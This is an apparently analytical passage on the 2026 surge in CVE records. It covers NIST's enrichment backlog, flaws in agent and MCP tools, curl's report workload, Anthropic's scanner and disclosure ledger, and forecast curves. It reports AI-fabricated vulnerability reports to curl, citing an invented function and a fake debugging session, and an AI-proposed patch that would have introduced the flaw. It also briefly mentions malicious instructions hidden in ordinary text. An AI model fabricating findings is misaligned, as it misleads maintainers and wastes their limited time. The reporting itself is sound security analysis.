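In *Two Months In*, Bos (2026) tracked the records published between 15 April and 15 June. Bos's company sells enrichment, so it benefits if NIST looks inadequate, but the counts are specific enough to check against the NVD.

| | Records | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Published, excluding rejected records | 13,441 | 100% |
| Selected for enrichment | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |
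| Given a NIST severity score | 2,645 | 20% |

Even after NIST dropped 38% of its intake, the selected records arrived at about 135 a day, which matched the rate for all records in 2025 and was already more than NIST could handle. It analysed about 109 of the new records a day, leaving 1,583 waiting in mid-June. The real shortfall was probably smaller than the 26 a day these figures imply, because some of the 1,583 had only just arrived and NIST was also working on records from before 15 April. The old definition of the backlog would also count the shelved records, giving a total of roughly 36,000 to 39,000, assuming NIST had not gone back to them.

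The rule might have worked at the volumes people expected when NIST wrote it. The inspector general projected more than 60,000 records for 2026, and Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast 70,135, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The table below applies Bos's 62% to several volumes and assumes that NIST still completes 3,500 records a month, its 2025 average.

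| Volume | All records a month | Priority records a month | Monthly change in queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general's projection | 5,000 | 3,100 | −400 |
| Gamblin's forecast | 5,845 | 3,630 | +130 |
| Mid-April to mid-June 2026 | 6,720 | 4,170 | +670 |
| August 2026 | 10,740 | 6,670 | +3,170 |

The break-even point is about 5,600 records a month. By August, NIST's 2025 pace would have covered a third of all new records and about half of the priority ones. NIST may have sped up since then or selected a smaller share, so the last row shows a possible backlog rather than a measured one.

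The latest coverage figure also dates from August. Poleg's *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated* finds that the NVD had put its own severity score on about an eighth of new records, down from over 90% in early 2024. Poleg reports that publications tripled, which alone would have cut coverage only to about 30%. The number of scores must therefore also have fallen by more than half, although Poleg says NIST's output stayed flat. One reason is that in April NIST stopped routinely scoring records that a numbering authority had already scored. The share of records that NIST enriches in any way is therefore higher than an eighth.

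Analysis seems to have become faster. In Bos's data, the median time to analysis fell from more than ten days in January to less than two in June. Bos notes that the median excludes records still awaiting analysis, which makes the most recent months look faster than they were. The dates are also unreliable. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that MITRE plans to retire the system responsible in 2027. Even a one-day error matters when the median is under two days, and small agent projects are more likely than large vendors to get their CVE numbers from MITRE.

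### Agent tools under the new rule

Nobody seems to have published the share of agent-software records that NIST leaves unenriched. The average for all software was 38% in the two months Bos covered, counting only records that NIST did not select. The share could easily be higher for agent tools, since many are young open-source projects that few federal agencies are likely to use.

Many agent tools could qualify as critical software under the definition that jericho.blog reproduces, which covers programs with direct or privileged access to computing resources and programs that control access to data. Read literally, this includes an MCP server that runs shell commands and probably a gateway that holds a company's keys. Without a public list of the products NIST treats as critical, an outsider can't predict how its analysts will classify a particular server.

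A flaw can also qualify once CISA lists it as exploited, but by then the attacks have started. The list leaves out many exploited flaws, as the Langflow attacks showed. In April it had 1,559 entries, while Flashpoint's commercial database listed more than 7,000 exploited flaws.

A record that misses all three classes may still have a severity score from another source, but it is more likely to lack the standard product name that automatic matching depends on. Assigning these names is the slowest part of enrichment, according to the inspector general, especially when a product is not yet in NIST's dictionary. A hundred flaws in a hundred new MCP servers would probably take analysts much longer to enrich than a hundred flaws in Chrome.

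Under a US statute, NIST's director "shall assign severity metrics" to identified flaws in open-source software. NIST's lawyers raised this in their reply to the inspector general on 23 April, eight days after NIST ended its practice of scoring every flaw. The inspector general answered that the law does not require NIST to calculate a score or use CVSS, and NIST conceded in its technical comments that it may not have to duplicate other people's scores. The argument about duplication is weaker for an open-source flaw that nobody else has scored.

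A researcher could easily measure the missing share by looking up the NVD status of the 401 records that Radical Notion lists for OpenClaw's main package, then doing the same for ordinary web frameworks' records from the same months. OpenClaw is famous, so the sample should also include some obscure MCP servers.

### Other sources of scores and product names

Numbering authorities already do much of the scoring. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the CVE Program's numbering authorities included severity scores with their records, and CISA's Vulnrichment programme scored records that lacked them.

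It is hard to know how consistent such scores are. The inspector general had two cybersecurity specialists score each of 69 flaws, and their results matched for only eight (12%). The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because a match required identical answers to all eight questions behind a CVSS score, and different answers can still produce similar scores. Two people who agreed on each question 77% of the time, independently of their other answers, would match on all eight 12% of the time. NIST says its analysts train for several months and double-check every score. According to Bos, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for the US government, requires providers to use NIST's scores.

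The inspector general also found at least 21,000 cases in which NIST and CISA had done the same enrichment task for the same flaw, at a cost to NIST of about $200,000. *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026), by former CISA section chief Tod Beardsley, defends having two programmes as useful redundancy. The wasted sum is small, and a second opinion has some value when scores vary this much. But CISA stopped assigning product names in December 2024 because the task took so long, so it no longer provides a backup for the task NIST is slowest at.

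Product data from the numbering authorities may help. According to an automated briefing, Tech Jacks Solutions' *NIST National Vulnerability Database (NVD) Expands to Include SSVC and "Affected" Information* (2026), the NVD would add this data and CISA's priority ratings on 17 June. Private databases are another substitute. Days after the April announcement, Garrity's *VulnCheck's Commitment to Expanding Access to Vulnerability Enrichment* (2026) offered the company's data to users who had relied on NIST. GCVE (2026), which runs a decentralised alternative, called the change structural and promoted its own automated enrichment. Both organisations stand to gain from NIST's retreat, though that doesn't make their data worse.

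### Money, automation and reform

Just Security's *NIST Can't Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* argues that the United States underinvests in the NVD, which it calls a public good. The sums are small by government standards. CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, about half of the total, so the NVD cost roughly $7.6 million that year. Tripling output would cost about $23 million a year if costs rose in proportion. More money alone would raise output slowly, because the last new team needed six months of training, about as long as CVE disclosures took to double in 2026.

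NIST is therefore trying automation. *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes an AI tool called V-etalon that helps enrich records, and in its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), NIST promised early results from an AI agent workflow in September. The inspector general estimated that scoring and product naming together took 80% of the time spent on each record. Halving the time spent on those two tasks would raise output by two-thirds, to about 5,800 records a month. To keep up with every record at August's volume, NIST would have to cut that time by about 84%, even if people spent no extra time checking the results.

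Some checking is necessary. When the inspector general repeated the scoring test with an AI model, the model's scores were about as inconsistent as the specialists'. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026) warns that automated enrichment could attach flaws to the wrong products, leave gaps that nobody audits and feed its mistakes into later analysis. A wrong product name can be worse than a missing one, because a company that uses the affected product may conclude it has nothing to fix.

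On 12 August, NIST published a request for information about redesigning the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), with comments due by 13 October. Among other things, NIST asked which tasks AI could take over and which should stay under human review (TechInformed). In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposes four structural changes meant to rebuild the wider CVE system. ITPro describes a proposal for vendors, researchers and numbering authorities to supply structured data, which the NVD would combine and standardise. CISA is also trying to improve records before they reach NIST, and published a framework for CVE data quality in September (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

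Dividing up the work should suit large vendors, which have security teams and know their own products. It would do less for a volunteer's MCP server, whose maintainer may never have filled in a CVE record. Somebody would still have to identify the affected versions and catch fabricated reports like those about SQLite. If NIST used the time it saved on large vendors' records to work on these small projects, coverage of agent tools could improve. But under the April priorities, most of that time would go to federal and critical software first.

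## Whether maintainers, vendors and users keep up

Once a flaw has a complete CVE record, a maintainer still has to write a fix and users have to install it. Maintainers, vendors and users each have their own queue, and when one group works faster, the next group's queue grows faster.

### False reports, then real ones

The fullest public record of a maintainers' queue comes from curl, the data transfer program. curl isn't agent software, but its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has documented its security reports for years. Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project was getting three or four reports a week in September 2025, and that a security team of seven assessed them.

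curl's bug bounty, which began in April 2019, paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, over 15% of reports described a real vulnerability in earlier years, but below 5% did in 2025. Many of the bad reports were made up by AI. One that Stenberg showed in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), named a function that does not exist and included a fake debugging session. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit bad reports.

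Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. But HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, found that report volumes had stayed flat or dipped at other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, while curl's rose sharply. Money alone therefore cannot explain why curl suffered more.

Reports dropped off when the bounty ended, then returned from about March without any payment. These were much better:

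| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2 a week | over 15% in earlier years |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | more than 7 a week | 15% to 16% |
| Late October 2026 | about 10 a day for several days | not yet known |

The 2024 figure comes from Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (18 May 2026), which describes receiving 18 reports in one day, as many as in two months two years earlier. The spring confirmation rate comes from daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another Stenberg post.

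At the 2025 rates, curl received at most one report of a real vulnerability about every six weeks. By spring 2026 it was getting about one a week. Total reports had doubled, but confirmed vulnerabilities had risen at least sixfold. A false report can be closed once somebody debunks it, but a real one needs a patch, a list of affected versions and a public advisory.

Better AI models probably explain why good reports became so common. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who invented flaws for money, but it can't explain the increase in good reports. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Django reported the same trend in an informal poll by Stenberg. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October invented reports were practically gone, and that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months had involved AI.

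Stenberg said in his talk that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. If the average were four hours, assessing ten reports a day would take five people working full-time, not counting the time to fix anything.

### How curl cut its workload

In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Maintainers rested and worked on neglected features, and no emergency forced them back. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, didn't know whether attackers had benefited. A pause doesn't remove flaws, and it can just delay reports of them. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, up from 18 in June, then a record according to daniel.haxx.se's *Release presentation*.

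In a more lasting response to late October's surge, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public since 26 October, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so most of the work is now visible to anyone who wants to help, and to attackers before a fix is ready. Stenberg accepts this risk because the flaws are minor, and says the maintainers are close to the limit of what they can manage.

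curl has also raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability. This will lower its CVE count even if the code and the reports stay the same, so a chart of curl's CVEs across 2026 will mix two counting rules. The project still can't ignore minor flaws entirely, because the CVE Program lets reporters appeal, and another organisation could then assign a CVE number.

Fixes can create more work for maintainers. When curl announces fixes, researchers give them to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the patches. AI also helps outsiders write code changes, which maintainers then have to review. Those submissions rose so steeply that curl now limits each contributor to two open at a time, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

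### Forty-five reports in one email

On 5 November an automated email from Anthropic told curl about 45 vulnerabilities. They came from OSS Scanner, a free service that curl had joined the previous month. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that projects which enrol receive reports without human review. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, went through the results:

| curl's verdict | Reports |
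|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Forty-one of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, partly because the standard for a vulnerability is stricter. The one completely wrong report proposed a patch that would have introduced the weakness it was meant to fix.

Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Yet the same scanner had already found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Under narrow conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Anthropic reported it on 15 September, and curl confirmed it within hours. The maintainers shortened their release cycle, so the fix came out 29 days later. They would have missed the flaw if they had stopped reading AI-assisted reports to save time.

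The team also worked through the November batch quickly, leaving only 11 problems unfixed after 13 days. However, curl has full-time maintainers, which most small open-source projects lack.

### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

OSS Scanner grew out of a larger effort in which Anthropic's models search open-source software for flaws. Anthropic publishes the totals on a dashboard, alongside a ledger of every flaw it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a digital fingerprint that outsiders can later check against the published details.

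| | 22 May 2026 | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | not available | 629 |
| Marked fixed, in the ledger | not available | 202 | 217 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

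In July, VulnCheck pointed out that 23,019 findings had led to only 126 published CVEs, and that more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's deadline for publishing details (The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026)). The criticism about the deadline is fair, but the comparison with 23,019 is weaker because that figure counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any crashes or suspected flaws that a model produces, before anyone has checked them.

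Most candidates are waiting to be checked. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to Anthropic (2026). Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers through this route, which left up to 4,147 confirmed flaws still to be reported. The true number is lower because some were duplicates or outside what the maintainers would fix. Anthropic attributes the delay to its own limited capacity and says it also considers how busy maintainers are.

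The review queue is also growing. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Over the next 25 days, Anthropic added nearly 9,000 candidates but only about 400 reviews. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to willing projects without reviewing them first. This avoids the bottleneck but leaves the checking to maintainers, as happened at curl.

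#### How many flaws got fixed

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasises the 217 flaws marked fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers but had no recorded fix. However, KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patches, including those from maintainers who never answered the report. By that count, maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, compared with 4% when only those marked fixed are counted.

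Even the 12% figure combines old reports with ones that were only a few weeks old. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches, according to longform.social: the 90-day disclosure period was still open, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who fix software were already overloaded. By November, the 90 days had long passed for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. If all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, 39% of the group would be patched. More than half of those early reports therefore had no known patch after five months. Counting unannounced fixes would raise the share, as would removing any duplicates from the 1,596.

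Known patches rose by about 100 a month between May and November, while reports rose by about 650. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. VulnCheck is therefore right that fixing has fallen behind, even by Anthropic's more favourable count.

VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is less convincing. It takes the rise in duplicates on the ledger, from two in September to about 1,650 in November, as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic waited. But Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings are the same bug. It labels already-known flaws "withdrawn", and only 419 findings had that label, some of them for other reasons. The duplicates are still a problem for maintainers, because Anthropic acknowledges that it had already reported many of them, and some maintainers probably had to assess the same bug twice.

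VulnCheck also cites curl's verdicts as a reason to doubt the 94.2% rate. That rate covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, and nobody had reviewed curl's 45 findings. The rate also counts real bugs that maintainers won't fix. The curl results suggest that a high share of findings can be real bugs even when few are vulnerabilities, so the 94.2% shouldn't be used to estimate how many CVEs the remaining candidates will produce.

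VulnCheck and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this debate. Neither company's figures cover the flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

### Record output from large vendors

Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed 622 in its July update, then a record, and more than 1,400 in October. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the October total was higher than that of any earlier full year and that Microsoft credited language models for the volume.

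These companies can fix far more flaws than they used to. Whether they are keeping up depends on how many they find, which monthly patch totals don't show.

Vendors have an advantage over volunteers because they control much of the search for flaws in their own products. Google's staff, for example, reported most of the flaws fixed in a recent Chrome update. A company can slow its scanner when engineers fall behind, or move people from new features to repairs, while curl's maintainers can't control how quickly outsiders send reports. But companies can't stop outsiders from running similar models on their products, so leaving known flaws in a backlog is risky.

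Anthropic's own systems show a similar advantage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) puts Anthropic's internal fixes at almost 30 times the number of patches on its open-source dashboard. An internal "issue" may be much smaller than a software vulnerability, so the ratio doesn't measure relative speed. But a company that owns a system can find a flaw, approve the change and install it without waiting for anyone else.

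### Fixes for agent tools

Agent tooling comes from a few large vendors and many small projects. Padilla compares MCP to the early days of npm, when many packages had a single author. Padilla also found no standard channel for reporting flaws in MCP servers.

Padilla's 68 reports don't show how quickly maintainers fix flaws. Forty-nine were still within the 90-day embargo, so their maintainers had not missed the deadline. The other 19 were public, but a public advisory can describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. To measure repair, Padilla could retest all 68 after the embargoes expire and count patched servers separately from those that have gone offline.

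Small agent projects are unlikely to get much help from OSS Scanner. Anthropic accepts established projects with a critical role in infrastructure or security, and new projects don't usually qualify. It also designed the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This spares a volunteer who maintains an MCP server from receiving 45 reports in one morning, but it leaves the search for flaws to anyone else with a capable model, including attackers.

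### How quickly users install fixes

A patch may take a long time to reach users after the maintainer publishes it. Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, many of them in phones, cars and televisions, whose owners often depend on the manufacturer for an update. Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not measure how widely people have installed them.

Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. That is slow for flaws attackers are already using. For agent tools, VulnCheck counted the Langflow servers that were still vulnerable but didn't give the total number of servers, so its count doesn't show what share operators had patched.

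CISA has tried to speed up the most urgent repairs. Its binding operational directives are compulsory for US federal civilian agencies and advisory for everyone else. Agencies previously had a flat 14 days to fix a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to Trend Micro (2026). The new directive, BOD 26-04, sets deadlines by risk. The shortest is three days, which The Next Web says applies when there is evidence of exploitation together with high impact or public exposure. An exploited flaw in an agent server that anyone on the internet can reach would therefore be more urgent than the same flaw on a closed network.

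Setting deadlines by risk makes sense when staff can't install every patch at once. CISA's list grew by 245 entries in 2025, and Trend Micro cites a projection of 290 to 300 for 2026, or about 25 a month. Agencies only have to fix the listed flaws in products they use, so this is manageable even when the CVE catalogue grows by more than 10,000 a month.

An agency can meet every deadline and still patch after attacks have begun. Attackers tried to exploit the Langflow flaw within a day of its disclosure, so a three-day deadline would have been too slow. If the deadline is counted from the day CISA lists a flaw, slow listing adds further delay.

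In the meantime, Trend Micro recommends "virtual patching", a kind of protection it sells that blocks attacks at the network or machine level without changing the vulnerable program. A filter can stop a known malicious request to a Langflow server, but it would have more trouble with a malicious instruction in ordinary text, because an attacker can reword it in many ways.

### Whether AI can speed up the repairs

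The optimistic case is that repair capacity will grow along with discovery, because the models that find flaws can also check reports and write and test patches. Some of this already works. Stenberg says that a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, used to be one of the hardest parts of a report and now takes a prompt or two. Mozilla's record month for Firefox fixes shows that a well-staffed team can turn AI findings into repairs on a large scale.

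In a smaller example, KIberblick's own AI-assisted search reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick attributes this rate to the checks it makes before reporting each flaw, which also limit how many it can report. The rate is far above the 12% for Anthropic's reports, but KIberblick chose its own projects, and the two sets of reports may differ in age and difficulty.

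Counting AI-written patches overstates how much they help maintainers. Some of the patches in curl's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Writing the fix usually took less time than assessing the report. If a report takes six hours to assess and two to fix, using AI to halve the fixing time saves one of the eight hours, while using it to halve the assessment time saves three.

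Assessment is harder to automate because it requires judging how people use the software. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. At curl, the models produced odd combinations of options that did misbehave but were unlikely to be used in any real application. A maintainer who relied on a model's ratings would still have too many flaws marked urgent. Stenberg notes that human reporters misjudge severity too, so a model doesn't need to be perfect to help, but it must get better at dismissing its own findings.

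curl has already added AI code analysers and AI reviews of new code, and reports have kept coming at the same pace. These tools may have prevented flaws that would otherwise have added to the queue, so their effect is hard to measure from the number of reports alone.

Maintainers may soon have less time to fix each serious flaw. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in January 2027. curl would have met that deadline for its September flaw with one day to spare, using full-time staff and a shortened release cycle.

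## What extrapolating the trends suggests

Forecasters published several estimates of the number of CVE records for 2026. With the year nearly over, every central estimate has turned out to be too low.

In February, FIRST (2026), an international association of security incident responders, forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. It raised its projection to about 66,000 in June. In late July, Carrier Management (2026) reported that 2026 was on pace to roughly double the 2025 total, which would mean about 100,000. In September, according to Mascellino, the site CVEForecast.org projected 96,000. The actual count had reached 109,348 by 5 December, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a monthly table built from the CVE Program's records.

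| Forecast | Total for 2026 | When the count passed it |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST's median, February | 59,427 | early September |
| FIRST's update, June | about 66,000 | mid-September |
| Carrier Management, July | about 100,000 | mid-November |
| CVEForecast.org, September | 96,000 | first half of November |
| FIRST's upper limit, February | 117,673 | not by 5 December |

The total will probably exceed the upper limit too. At November's pace of about 574 records a day, it would pass the limit around 20 December and end the year near 124,000. FIRST's own count may pass it sooner, since FIRST recorded 49,972 CVEs for 2025 and Epoch AI's table has only 47,801.

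### Why the median failed

The top of FIRST's forecast range for 2025 was 50,000 CVEs, and the actual total came within 28 of that. A result so close to the limit suggests that the range was too low, although Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) calls it "bang on". FIRST then changed its method, aiming to describe the range of possible outcomes as well as get the central estimate right. The new model also accounts for a change in CVE publication patterns in 2017 and 2018, and it allows for larger surprises above the median than below. For 2026, the upper limit was about 58,000 above the median and the lower limit 29,000 below it.

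The wide interval did better than the median, but its upper bound was four times its lower bound, so the outcome was unlikely to fall outside it. The interval included both 30,000 and 100,000 vulnerabilities, and FIRST itself called the difference between preparing for those two numbers "strategic".

The median failed because of a structural break, which is a change in the process that produces the data. Extrapolating a fitted trend assumes that this process stays the same. After a break, most of the data still come from the old conditions, which keeps the forecast too low until enough new months accumulate. The usual error margins don't help much, because they are based on how far the data fell from the trend before the break.

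FIRST's June update applied exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, to daily record counts from January 2020 to the end of April 2026. Only about three weeks of that data came after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model projected between 5,300 and 6,200 records for each remaining month of 2026. The actual count was 28% higher than projected in May, more than twice as high in August and three times as high in November.

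Some data from after a break in the trend isn't always enough to correct a forecast. CVEForecast.org projected 96,000 CVE records for the year. The count was just over 67,000 on 18 September, so the forecast allowed for about 8,500 records a month until the end of the year, compared with more than 12,000 in August.

### Two baselines for one forecast

FIRST said in June that CVE volume was running 46.3% above its original forecast, yet its revised 2026 forecast of 66,000 CVEs is only 11% above the February median of 59,427. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives the 46.3% and the February median together as if they shared a baseline, which they don't.

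The calculation appears in Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*. Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, compared the 20,293 records published from January to April with a monthly forecast of 13,873 for the same period:

20,293 ÷ 13,873 ≈ 1.463

Those monthly forecasts add up to 43,757 for the year, well below the published median and 12% below the 2025 total. FIRST's February announcement, however, said 2026 would be the first year above 50,000. About a third of the overshoot comes from this low starting point, because the same four months of 2025 already had 15,941 records.

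The published median of 59,427 was quite accurate through April, and the large error came later. Spreading it across the year in the same proportions as the monthly forecasts gives 18,841 by the end of April, and the actual count was about 8% higher.

Gamblin attributed the early overshoot mostly to cataloguing. GitHub published 4,313 records in those four months, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was assigning CVE numbers to old advisories. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837. Together, these two increases about equalled the net increase across the whole catalogue. Gamblin concluded that this was "not a vulnerability explosion" and expected GitHub's growth to level off once it had worked through the old advisories. That was a reasonable reading of the data up to April, but the monthly total then tripled by November.

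In Epoch AI's data, high- and critical-severity records rose from 2,035 in January to 7,995 in November, while their share of the total barely changed, from 48% to 46%. For the year as a whole, these data don't support Gamblin's description, which also has most of the extra volume as low-severity advisories.

A forecast of CVE records is a poor forecast of attacks. Gamblin counts a record as actionable if CISA lists the flaw as exploited or if EPSS, a system that estimates the chance of exploitation, scores it above 10%. Of the 7,773 records forecast for GitHub between May and December, Gamblin expected only 47 to qualify. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises the FIRST team's view that disclosures have increased far more than exploitation. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) shows that CISA added an average of 18.9 flaws a month to its list over three years. It added 30 in August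 2026, slightly below the peak of 32 in March 2025.

### Fitting a curve to 2026

Google's monthly totals for January and August 2026, 5,045 and 10,740, give a doubling time of about 6.4 months. December 2027 is 16 months after August, so

exponential growth: 10,740 × 2^(16/6.4) ≈ 60,000 a month

straight line: 10,740 + 16 × (10,740 − 5,045)/7 ≈ 24,000 a month

Both curves pass exactly through the two points, so the points can't show which is right. In September, a third curve that levelled off near 11,000 also looked reasonable, because Greig reports that July's total was already above 10,000 and growth might nearly have stopped. Epoch AI's table then recorded 14,922 for September and 17,001 for October, both above that level.

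Some of the apparent levelling-off came from counting too early. SOCRadar's September page had 10,536 records for August, while Epoch AI's December table has 12,252, or 16% more. The two sources agree within 2% for May, June and July, so a difference in counting rules is unlikely to explain the gap. Either records dated August reached the databases late or SOCRadar had not finished collecting them. Poleg (2026) rechecks each month's count for three months because late publications and rejections keep changing it.

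The projection also depends on the choice of source. Epoch AI's figures, 4,275 for January and 12,252 for August, give a doubling time of 4.6 months instead of 6.4. That raises the projection for December 2027 from 60,000 records a month to about 136,000.

With data up to November, there are eleven points to fit. An S-curve, which rises slowly, steepens and then flattens towards a ceiling, can take this form:

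N(t) = 4,000 + (C − 4,000) ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here t is the number of months since January, C is the ceiling, m is the point of fastest growth and r sets the steepness. The table compares two of these curves, one with a ceiling of 20,000 (r = 0.58, m = 6.9) and one with a ceiling of 40,000 (r = 0.38, m = 10.8), with a straight line and an exponential drawn through the January and November values.

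| Curve | Average error, January to November 2026 | Records in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 18% | 34,000 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 20,000 | 4% | 20,000 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 40,000 | 8% | 40,000 |
| Exponential, doubling every 5 months | 8% | 105,000 |

The straight line fits the whole year poorly because it overshoots April, May and June by about 40%. The other three curves all fit the data fairly closely, but their projections for December 2027 differ fivefold.

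The lower S-curve fits best, but it has more adjustable parameters than the exponential, which makes a good fit easier. November's count of 17,223, only 1% above October's, also improves its fit. If that count rises by as much as August's did, it will already be at the lower curve's ceiling of about 20,000. November also has 1,493 records without a severity score, compared with 866 for October, so some of its records still await processing. The counts for December and January should show whether growth really slowed.

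Published forecasts for later years are no better a guide, because they predate the surge. In February, FIRST forecast medians of 51,018 for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028. It described this as continued growth, although both figures are below its median for 2026. Twelve months at November's rate would produce about 207,000, which is more than FIRST's upper limit of nearly 193,000 for 2028. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, expects AI-assisted discovery and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term, but she gives no figure that could be checked later.

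### How far the agent indicators can reach

There is much less data on agent software than in the CVE catalogue. Most agent software indicators have only two comparable counts, which can't show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. A cautious rule is to project no further ahead than the period the counts cover. The last column below follows this rule and assumes that the measured pace continues, so later data can prove each projection wrong.

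| Indicator | Comparable counts | Doubling time | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in the official MCP registry | 5, from May to October 2026 | about 2 months | 95,000 to 107,000 at the end of 2026 |
| Exposed systems running 44 AI products | 2, in October 2025 and July 2026 | 13 months, or about 2 years without OpenClaw | 350,000 to 440,000 in April 2027 |
| Exposed MCP servers | none | unknown | none |
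| Agentic AI's share of CVE records | 2, for 2024 and 2025 | about 8 months | 1.6% for 2026 |
| New leaked secrets for AI services | 2, for 2024 and 2025 | 14 months | 2.3 million in 2026 |
| Newly exploited flaws in AI products | 2, for 2025 and early 2026 | 3 to 9 months | 45 to 110 in the second half of 2026 |

Only the registry has enough counts to show the shape of its growth, and its pace was fairly steady between May and October. Continuing at that pace would produce between three and seven million servers by the end of 2027. That is possible if agents start publishing servers automatically, but part of the growth comes from listing older servers, which will eventually run out.

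The share of CVE records that concern agentic AI can't keep growing exponentially. It tripled between 2024 and 2025, and if it tripled every year it would pass 100% in 2030. The projection of 1.6% for 2026 would mean about 2,000 agentic AI records if the year ends with a total near 124,000. Testing that projection would require repeating the original count with the same definition of agentic AI.

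OpenClaw's records are a poor basis for a trend because they appeared in large batches, although they look like a longer series. SOCRadar's table has 581 of them, which ranks OpenClaw tenth among all vendors, ahead of Siemens and Mozilla. None of the 581 was in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

The most useful next step for measuring exposed MCP servers would be for Censys to repeat its 2026 scan with the same probe and rules. A third count of the 44 AI products would also help by showing whether exposure kept rising after OpenClaw's first burst of popularity.

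### What could sustain the growth or end it

The curves can't show which causes of growth will persist. The case for continued growth is strongest for the number of components, because developers are still publishing new servers quickly and companies are connecting agents to more of their systems.

AI also speeds up coding. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) cites a survey of 831 engineers in which 97% already used AI coding assistants. More code usually means more flaws, even if each line is no worse. The Trend Micro study of MCP repositories also found some signs that AI-written servers are worse.

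DefectDojo also argues that finding a flaw has become far cheaper. It says a model about 600 times cheaper than Mythos found the same prominent flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. If that result generalises, volunteers and attackers will soon be able to run searches that only large companies could afford in spring 2026. DefectDojo sells vulnerability management software and used the same article to promote a product based on Mythos, so it benefits if customers expect the surge to last. But curl's maintainers, who sell no such product, have also kept finding flaws with new rounds of AI scanning.

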